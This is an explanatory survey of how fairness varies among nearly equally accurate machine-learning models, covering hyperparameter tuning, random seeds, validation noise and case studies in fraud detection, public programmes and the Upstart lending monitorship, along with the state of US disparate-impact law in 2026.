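*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the largest possible set of this kind. It treats a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about $N$ people, so there are $2^N$ models. Each decision that differs from the most accurate model's adds $|2\eta-1|$ expected errors, where $\eta$ is the person's probability of a positive label. A model belongs to the set if its total added errors stay within the tolerance. With 1,000 people, a tolerance of two percentage points allows 20 added expected errors.

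To see what a typical member looks like, they draw models at random from the set.

1. Start with the most accurate model.
2. Go through the people in random order. If the model would stay within the tolerance with a person's decision changed, toss a fair coin to decide whether to change it. Otherwise use the most accurate model's decision.
3. Make 10,000 passes, discard the first 500 and keep the model after every tenth pass, which leaves 950 models.

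The fairest model among those with nearly equal error can be found without sampling, because it makes the same changes as group thresholds. The fairest models therefore lie on the limit curve.

On German Credit and on Heritage Health, a dataset of 184,308 records, this deliberate choice closed the parity gap and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, closing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Dai and colleagues had to estimate $\eta$ with a logistic regression, so that model's errors affect the figures, although boosted trees gave similar results.

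Choosing a model at random reduced the parity gap much less than choosing one deliberately. On German Credit, with an error tolerance of two points, one in 40 randomly chosen models had a gap at least 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. Deliberate choice removed the whole gap with a tolerance of 0.4 points.

The uniform population of 2,000 people from the section on the limit curve, where the gap is 0.25 and exact parity adds 0.0125 to the error, shows why. In a large population, a random model from the set changes a person's decision with probability

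$$\frac{1}{1+e^{C|2\eta-1|}},$$

where $C$ depends on the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.0125, $C$ is about 9. Somebody with $\eta = 0.4$ then has a 14% chance of a changed decision, and somebody with $\eta = 0.2$ has a chance below 1%. The typical random model changes about 190 decisions and uses up nearly the whole tolerance, but its gap is still about 0.25, because the changes go in both directions and cancel. Only one random model in 40 has a gap below about 0.23. The group thresholds change 250 decisions, add the same error and close the gap.

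Random changes to decisions cancel more completely in larger populations, which may be why random sampling helped on German Credit, which has 1,000 people, but hardly at all on Heritage Health. Randomly varied linear models did better on Heritage Health than random lists of decisions. A trained model changes its decisions for similar people together, so the changes cancel less.

Dai and colleagues point out that ordinary training may never produce some of the models in their set. Deliberately choosing a model for parity also uses each person's group, as thresholds do, and changes more decisions in the smaller group. On German Credit, it reached parity by changing 11.6% of the decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men, but these figures rely on the dataset's column for sex, which is unreliable.

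### Models that training produces

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much parity varies among trained models on three datasets: Adult, mortgage applications in New York, and a census task of predicting employment. They drew 3,000 people from a dataset, trained 5,000 models of one type on random parts of that sample, and repeated this with 45 samples. They then measured each model's parity gap between white people and everybody else on the full dataset, so the noise of a small validation set does not inflate the spread.

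The largest and smallest parity gaps were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. However, these gaps are the extremes among 225,000 models. The table gives average accuracy and the average parity gap, with the standard deviation of the gap in brackets.

| Model | Adult | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.4% / 0.098 (0.010) | 78.0% / 0.073 (0.015) | 73.4% / 0.300 (0.021) |
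| Random forest | 81.8% / 0.060 (0.013) | 81.0% / 0.032 (0.014) | 74.8% / 0.192 (0.052) |
| Boosted trees | 82.1% / 0.109 (0.013) | 80.8% / 0.063 (0.013) | 78.0% / 0.194 (0.013) |

On Adult, the parity gaps of two retrained models of the same type typically differ by only one or two points. Changing the type matters more. The forests' average gap is 4.9 points smaller than that of the boosted trees, and their accuracy is only 0.3 points lower. The forests had ten trees with a maximum depth of five, while the other models used default settings, so the difference may reflect regularisation as much as model type.

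Retraining the same model also brings quickly diminishing returns. The expected gain from one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After $t$ models from the same random process, that chance averages at most $1/(t+1)$. Hays and colleagues found that by about 60 models, each further one reduced the expected gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. They also derived a stopping rule for developers who do not know how the gaps are distributed. The rule puts an upper limit on the chance that another model will be an improvement. After 100 models, that limit is 7.4% with 95% confidence. The rule works for random search over hyperparameters, where each setting is drawn independently from fixed ranges, but not for methods such as FairBO that use earlier results to choose the next setting.

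The spread would probably be smaller in practice. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger samples to vary less, and lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records.

Simple models can also differ in parity. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, examine classifiers that label a person positive if at least one of a few if-then rules applies. Listing every good rule set can take too long, so one of their methods divides the possible rule sets into random cells and lists only the good ones in a randomly chosen cell, which gives each good rule set nearly the same chance of being sampled. On COMPAS, they show rule sets of similar accuracy with very different parity gaps by race. But accuracy across the whole collection runs from 56% to 65%, and giving everybody the same label is about 55% accurate, so some of the rule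 sets with small gaps may do little more than give everybody the same label.

The random forests that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues trained on Adult show most clearly how much parity can vary with hyperparameters. Their search looked for both the most and the least biased forests, and each run found about 600 on average within the accuracy limit described earlier.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
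| Accuracy | 83% | 85.7% |
| Average odds difference (mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates) | 5.8% | 19.0% |
| Equal opportunity difference (gap in true positive rates) | 4.8% | 32.3% |

The validation set held a quarter of Adult, including roughly 450 women with high incomes, so the gap in true positive rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 27-point range is far too wide to be sampling noise.

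None of these figures is a parity gap, and the parity gap may have varied much less. Only 11.3% of the women in Adult have a positive label, so if the whole range of 0.275 came from women's true positive rate, their selection rate would change by 0.275 × 0.113, or about three percentage points.

### What a random seed changes

Part of the difference between two hyperparameter settings may come from random choices made during training. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, 2023) trained 50 neural networks with the same settings and data split. The networks had similar F1 scores, a measure of predictive performance, but their average odds differences varied more.

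A network starts from random weights and sees the training data in a new random order on each pass. Ganesh and colleagues varied one of these while fixing the other, and tracked the parity gap from pass to pass. The gaps of networks with the same data order but different starting weights rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.03 for networks that shared only their starting weights. The most recent batches have the strongest influence on the final network, and they affect small groups most. On a census income task, women with high incomes were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their predicted label change during the later passes.

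The number of passes through the training data is a hyperparameter. Ganesh and colleagues found that average odds varied as much between passes 100 and 300 of one run as between 200 separate runs. Somebody who picks the pass with the smallest gap is therefore mostly picking a data order that happened to produce a small gap. The final network does have that smaller gap, at least on the data used to pick it, but the same number of passes will not reproduce it in a new run. Measuring the gap after each of many passes in one run also shows how much it varies, without training 50 networks.

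Changing the training sample has similar effects. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and calculated, for each person, how often two of the models made the same prediction. With random forests on COMPAS, agreement was below 70% for about half the defendants and close to 50%, the rate expected from two coin tosses, for nearly a quarter.

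Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote and withheld a decision where agreement was below 75%. On most benchmarks, the groups' error rates were nearly equal without any fairness method, though not on Adult with men and women as the groups. Voting does not reliably produce parity, because it removes random differences between models but not a gap that comes from unequal base rates. It can even widen the gap. In the earlier example with degrees and long working hours, an overgrown tree that memorised its training data had a gap of 0.10. A majority vote of many such trees, each trained on fresh data, would make the same decisions as the best classifier, whose gap is 0.20.

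### Noise in the measured gap and the best of 100 settings

Even a fixed model has a different measured gap on every validation set. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{n_0}+\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_1}},$$

where $s$ is a group's selection rate and $n$ the number of its members in the validation set. With 500 people per group and selection rates near 0.3, it is 0.029. The error of a model that misclassifies 20% of the same 1,000 people has a standard error of only 0.013, so the gap is much the noisier of the two measures.

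If a developer tried 100 settings with the same true gap and independent measurement errors, the smallest measured gap would on average be 2.5 standard errors, or about 0.07, below the true gap.

In practice, the models' measurement errors are correlated, because the developer scores all the models on the same people. If the validation set contains unusually many well-paid women, every model's gap looks smaller, and this shared error doesn't affect which model wins. Only people the models disagree about can change the ranking. Suppose any two models disagree about 10% of each group, equally often in each direction. The part of the error that differs between models then has a standard deviation of 0.014 instead of 0.029, and the best of 100 models looks about 0.035 better than it is. The shared error still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to make the gap look too large as too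 small.

If the models' true gaps also differ, some of the winner's lead is real. The next table assumes that true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.013, as for the boosted trees on Adult above, and that both the gaps and the errors are normally distributed. It also assumes, as before, that any two models disagree about 10% of people.

| People per group in the validation set | Apparent improvement of the best of 100 | Real improvement |
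|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.073 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

With 150 people per group, four fifths of the improvement disappears on new data. With 5,000, nearly all of it remains.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ran this experiment on real data. They drew 100 models at random from 10,000 that differed only in the training sample or the random seed, picked the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and measured its gap on a separate test set. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table shows how the chosen model's test gap compared with the average of the 100, and how often the chosen model had the smallest test gap.

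| Model (what varied) | Adult: change in gap | Adult: also best on test | German Credit: change in gap | German Credit: also best on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (sample) | −0.045 | 73% | −0.002 | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression (sample) | −0.017 | 64% | −0.014 | 1.8% |
| Random forest (sample) | −0.010 | 37% | −0.006 | 1.3% |
| Random forest (seed) | −0.006 | 30% | +0.002 | 0.4% |

All the reductions on Adult were statistically significant, and none of the changes on German Credit were. Choosing one of 100 models at random would find the fairest 1% of the time, and on German Credit, choosing with the evaluation set was little better. The German Credit models also had small parity gaps from the start, which left little room for improvement.

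On Adult, the chosen forests performed slightly better than average and the chosen logistic regressions slightly worse. Laufer and colleagues measured performance as the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, which is not the same as error.

### How often tuning picks a worse setting

A search can replace a good setting with a worse one that scored better on the validation set by chance. This is a greater danger than an optimistic score, which does no harm if the chosen setting is still the best one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measure this by following the leading setting through a search. If the default setting has a test error of 0.200, a later leader has 0.180, and the final choice has 0.190, the search has lost half of the improvement it had found.

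A reanalysis covered tuning runs from seven published collections, leaving out those in which tuning hardly improved on the starting point. In about 60% of the runs, no configuration that had led earlier in the search would have done better on the test data than the final choice. In about 10%, the final choice was no better than the starting point. These figures concern predictive performance. Gains are probably lost more often when a search also minimises the parity gap, since the gap is the noisier measure.

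More validation data reduces the problem. Among the earlier studies that Schneider and colleagues review, Schröder and colleagues (2025) found that ten-fold cross-validation brought validation and test scores closer together than a single validation set did. Lévesque (2018) tuned models on 118 datasets and got better results on new data by drawing a new random split for each setting. This seems at odds with the benefit of a shared validation set, but new splits also keep a long search from adapting to the peculiarities of one set of people. Lévesque also found that reserving extra data just for the final choice made results worse. According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), the field has no agreed remedy.

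However the final model is chosen, it still needs a score from a test set. Selection does not bias that score, but the score is still noisy, so it should come with a confidence interval. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate such an interval for the parity gap.

1. Pair each person from one group with a person from the other.
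2. Subtract the two predicted labels (1 for positive, 0 for negative) in each pair.
3. Use the average and the standard deviation of these differences to calculate a confidence interval with Student's t-distribution.
4. Take the end of the interval that is further from zero as the upper limit on the gap.

Luo and colleagues apply this calculation to the worst case over every model that might use a given set of processed features, and their program returns no solution if the upper limit exceeds the permitted gap. The same calculation works for a single tuned classifier. Suppose the classifier selects 32% of one group and 28% of the other, with 500 test cases in each. The measured gap is 0.04, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, so the true gap could exceed 0.05. If the measured gap were 0.03, showing that the true gap is below 0.05 would take about 4,000 test cases per group.

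A developer who tests one candidate after another until one passes is using the test set to choose a model, which brings back the bias. To avoid this, the developer has to choose the candidate before looking at the test data or use a stricter confidence level for each additional candidate.

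## Evidence from fraud detection, lending and public programmes

Banks and public agencies rarely judge a classifier by its misclassification error and parity gap. Studies of their data use measures suited to each decision, so the results are not directly comparable with the fronts in the earlier sections.

| Field | Measure of performance | Measure of fairness | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
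| Bank account fraud | share of frauds caught | ratio of false positive rates across age groups | hyperparameters |
| Public programmes | share of the selected cases that are true positives | ratio of true positive rates | cut-offs for each group |
| Consumer loans | a confidential measure of prediction error | ratio of approval rates | hyperparameters and features |

Only the lending work compares selection rates, and it uses their ratio instead of their difference.

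### Tuning a bank's fraud detector

In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues tuned classifiers on more than 500,000 bank account applications from a six-month period. Four of the five researchers worked for Feedzai, which builds fraud detection systems. A positive label marks an application as suspected fraud and the bank refuses it, so a false positive is an honest applicant who is refused an account.

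Only about one application in 100 was fraudulent, so misclassification error is a poor guide. A classifier that flags no applications has an error of 1% and a parity gap of zero. One that catches 68% of the frauds and refuses 5% of honest applicants is more useful, even though its error is about 5.3%. The researchers therefore maximised recall (the true positive rate) while keeping the false positive rate below 5%. They measured fairness as the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, so a ratio of 100% means that honest applicants in every age group are equally likely to be refused.

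Cruz and colleagues searched over five types of model, their hyperparameters and the share of frauds in the training data. They ran each search method 15 times and trained more than 10,000 models in total. Some searches maximised recall alone, and others maximised a weighted sum of recall and the fairness ratio. The table gives average test results as recall / ratio, in per cent. TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation.

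| Search method | Tuned for recall alone | Tuned for both aims |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1 / 45.0 | 62.6 / 68.6 |
| TPE | 68.5 / 33.7 | 59.2 / 80.0 |
| Hyperband, equal weights | 68.4 / 35.2 | 52.6 / 81.3 |
| Hyperband, adjusted weights | 68.4 / 35.2 | 64.0 / 74.2 |

The last row has the best balance. Tuning for both aims raised the ratio from 35.2% to 74.2% and lowered recall by 4.4 points. The risk of refusal for honest applicants in the worst-off age group fell from about 2.8 times that of honest applicants in the best-off group to about 1.3 times.

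In that version, the program resets the weight on recall at each stage to 0.5 + 0.5 × (average ratio − average recall), with both averages taken over the models it has just trained. If those models average a recall of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.40, the weight on recall falls to 0.4 and the search favours fairness more. Equal weights pushed the search much further towards fairness and lowered recall by almost 16 points.

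Tuning for recall alone steered the search towards unfair models, and a bank that looked only at recall would have had no reason to notice. Hyperband and TPE, which concentrate on promising settings, found models with at most 0.4 points more recall than random search did, but their fairness ratios were about 10 points lower.

Cruz and colleagues calculate that the model from the last row would approve 411 more honest older applicants a month than the one tuned for recall alone. If the dataset contains all of the bank's applications, about 830 a month are fraudulent, and the model from the last row would miss about 37 more of them because its recall is lower. Both models have the same 5% cap on false positives, so approving more honest older applicants probably means refusing more honest younger ones.

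Suppose that a quarter of applicants are older, that both age groups have the same fraud rate and recall, and that the classifier refuses 5% of honest applicants overall. Raising the ratio from 35.2% to 74.2% then cuts the parity gap from roughly 6.2 points to 1.6. Misclassification error rises by only 0.04 points, because fraud is rare and missing a few more cases adds few errors.

Hyperparameter tuning also did better here than the specialised reductions method. When the researchers added reductions to the search, only one reductions model reached the Pareto front, and every run selected boosted trees with no fairness method. They did not test group thresholds on the bank's data, although a bank usually knows its applicants' ages.

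### Programmes with a fixed number of places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases. A positive label brings a benefit or an inspection.

| Programme | Places | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 in four months | white / non-white people |
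| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose, California | some of 4,500 properties | richer / poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, San Salvador | 10,000 of about 300,000 pupils | pupils who are old for their grade / others |
| Help for teachers' funding requests on the DonorsChoose website | 1,000 in two months | schools with more / less poverty |

The first three were projects with the agencies responsible. The fourth uses public data and an imagined programme.

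With a fixed number of places, one number settles how accurate the selection is. Suppose that a programme selects $k$ of $n$ people, that $P$ of the $n$ have positive labels, and that $TP$ of those it selects do. It makes $k - TP$ false positives and $P - TP$ false negatives, so its error is

$$\frac{k + P - 2\,TP}{n}.$$

With $k$ and the number of positive labels fixed, only $TP$ can change. Precision, the share of selected people with positive labels, is $TP/k$, so the model with the highest precision also has the lowest error. If precision in San Salvador fell by one percentage point, the programme would reach 100 fewer of the pupils who would drop out. This would add 200 errors among 300,000 pupils and raise misclassification error by only about 0.07 percentage points, but the loss could still matter to the programme.

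When the number of places is fixed, a model also can't close the parity gap by rejecting everybody, as in the trivial solution from the tuning experiments, because it has to fill every place. It can only move places from one group to another. Each move lowers the expected number of true positives by the difference in probability between the person who loses the place and the person who gains it. The first moves lower it very little because both people are close to the cut-off, as on the limit curve.

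Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' recall, so their target was equal opportunity. They trained models with a grid of types and hyperparameters, chose models and cut-offs on data from the period after the training data, and tested them on the period after that. This is a harder test than a random split because conditions change over time.

Tuning alone did not remove the disparities. In a first experiment on the jail data, all the models had significant disparities, so picking the fairest would not have been enough. In the models chosen without regard to fairness, one group's recall was between 50% and 250% higher than the other's, depending on the programme. The bank's search had found much fairer models through tuning, so how much tuning can reduce disparities evidently depends on the data.

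The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off. For each person, they calculated what share of the group's true positives the programme would reach if it selected everyone in the group from the highest score down to that person. They then filled the places from the lowest share upwards across all groups, which gives the groups nearly equal recall. On later data, the adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the programmes, which is five people in a programme with 500 places. In Johnson County, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and afterwards the two were about equal.

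Statistical tests found no significant difference in precision, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. Such tests cannot rule out a small loss when they compare few time periods, so the size of the measured changes is better evidence than the p-values.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity may help explain the small losses. Among the highest scores, true positives are common on both sides of the cut-off, so small adjustments may be enough. They did not test this, and scarcity can also have the opposite effect. In the uniform population of 2,000 people from the section on the limit curve, group 0's probabilities run from 0 to 0.8 and group 1's from 0.2 to 1, so everyone with a probability above 0.8 is in group 1.

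| Places | Precision, highest probabilities first | Precision, equal recall | Precision, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| 200 | 92.0% | 86.9% | 86.0% |

With 200 places, the 200 people with the highest probabilities are all in group 1, so any place for group 0 goes to someone with a clearly lower one. Having few places eases the conflict only if both groups have enough people with probabilities near the top. That was probably true in Johnson County, where precision stayed about the same at every number of places the researchers tried.

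A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately and combined their selections, did worse for a small group. Hispanic people made up 11% of the Johnson County data, and the model that looked best for them did so partly by chance. Its precision was overestimated, so the method gave the group too few places and their recall fell short. When the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%, the method matched the simpler one.

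### Searching for a less discriminatory lending model

US credit law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or on a close proxy for it. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) divides the test for disparate impact into three questions.

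1. Does the model harm a protected group disproportionately?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that also serves this need?

Hyperparameter tuning matters legally under the third question, because an alternative can be the same type of model with different settings. Separate thresholds for each race would probably count as disparate treatment, so lenders look for a single model that applies the same rule to everyone.

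Upstart's software decides and prices consumer loans for banks. In 2020, two advocacy organisations objected to its use of information about applicants' education, and the three parties agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor divided each protected group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a reason to search for alternatives. The ratio of Black to white applicants' approval rates was below 0.90. The same ratio can correspond to a small or a large parity gap, depending on the approval rates.

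The monitor generated candidate models by dropping combinations of variables and retuning the hyperparameters. It excluded most of them because they were too inaccurate or did not improve the ratios, and it examined two in detail. The error measure is Upstart's own and covers both defaults and early repayment.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error, in points on Upstart's scale | +4.8 | +15.3 |
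| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher, at least 0.90 |
| Number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both alternatives would raise Upstart's fee income, because it earns a fee on each accepted loan, but the banks and investors who fund the loans would earn less. Model 2 predicted defaults about as well as the existing model. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its software before the analysis was complete.

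### How much accuracy a lender has to give up

The monitor accepted an alternative model if its average error exceeded the existing model's by no more than one standard error. The standard error of the existing model's average error was 10 points. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not. Upstart refused to adopt the rule, and the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the parties could not agree.

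Upstart wanted to compare the two models on the same borrowers. Hypothetical errors on five parts of the validation data show why the two approaches can disagree.

| Portion of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative | 475 | 494 | 506 | 514 | 536 | 505 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of 10, so the monitor's rule accepts the alternative. But the alternative is 4 to 6 points worse on every portion, and a direct comparison leaves little doubt that it is less accurate. Most of that standard error comes from differences in borrowers across portions, which affect both models alike.

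Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, but the monitor replies that a statistically reliable difference can still be too small to matter in practice. The monitor trained a similar pair of models on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to drop, so the alternative may have had an unfair advantage on the later loans.

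The margin of uncertainty is also an odd measure of how much performance a lender can give up. It shrinks as the validation data grow, so a lender with more data would only have to accept smaller losses. With 15 portions instead of five, the monitor calculated a margin of about 5 points, but considered this too narrow because the portions overlapped. The monitor also argued, more convincingly, that a lender that rebuilds a model only when its performance drops by 5% cannot easily call a smaller drop unacceptable if it would reduce a disparity.

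Relman Colfax argues that lenders would rarely adopt an alternative model if it had to match the existing one's accuracy exactly. The existing model was optimised for accuracy, so most alternatives will look slightly less accurate. Upstart answers that it depends on accurate predictions more than a traditional bank does, because investors fund its loans.

Other lenders set different limits on how much performance they will give up for a fairer model. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1% to 2% of the best performance, but search methods varied greatly between companies. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports similar tolerances, and another rule under which an alternative only has to outperform an earlier version of the lender's own system. According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory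 Algorithms* (2025), a 2024 paper on fair lending by Talia Gillis, Vincent Meursault and Berk Ustun argues that organisations need practical tools and guidelines for turning the legal requirement into a technical search.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) proposes requiring companies to make reasonable efforts to search for less discriminatory models, because models with similar accuracy can treat groups differently and a better alternative will nearly always exist. The improvement may be small, though. In the earlier experiments on near-equal models, retraining the same type of model usually moved the parity gap on the Adult dataset by only a point or two.

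### US law at the end of 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against lending discrimination. On April 22, 2026, it removed the disparate-impact test from the regulation and declared that the Act does not recognise such claims, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on July 21 and that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

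On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations sued in Massachusetts over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 counts this as the second suit against the rule (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

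The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015. State law also still applies. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

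The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, which took effect in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders towards choices based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A hyperparameter search uses race to compare models but not to decide about individual applicants, so lenders and their critics may disagree about whether it counts as a choice based on race.

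### Missing outcomes and confidential models

A less discriminatory lending model differs from the existing one mainly by approving people the existing one refused. Lenders have no repayment records for those people, so they can measure the new model's errors on past borrowers but not on many of the people the change affects.

The profit estimates for Upstart depend heavily on how this gap is filled. The monitor assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which makes any alternative that disagrees with them look worse. Suppose the existing model predicts that 1,000 refused applicants each have a 70% chance of repaying. Approving them all would then be expected to lead to 300 defaults, but only 200 if their true chance is 80%. The monitor found that the existing model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults on past loans, so the real loss of profit could be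 smaller than estimated.

This problem is smaller in public programmes. Schools know which pupils return the next year whether or not the pupils received support, and San Jose eventually inspects all its apartment buildings. The labels in these programmes can still be poor measures of need. The jail data, for example, record who went back to jail, which depends partly on policing, as do the arrest records in COMPAS.

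Lenders often also have to estimate which group each applicant belongs to. Upstart's monitor used estimates of applicants' race and left out groups such as Native Americans because the estimates for them were too unreliable. Errors in such estimates carry over into the approval ratios.

Outsiders can check few of the results. The data from the bank and the three agencies are confidential, and the public version of the 2022 monitoring report leaves out the existing model's average error and the approval ratios. Without the average error, a reader cannot tell whether an increase of 4.8 points is large or small.

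The published cases may also be unrepresentative. Cruz and colleagues worked mainly for a company that sells the kind of system they studied, and Rodolfa and colleagues chose examples from their own projects. Upstart agreed to outside scrutiny and let the monitor publish its findings, which Relman Colfax suspects many other companies would have refused. A lender that searched and found no acceptable alternative would have little reason to publish the result.
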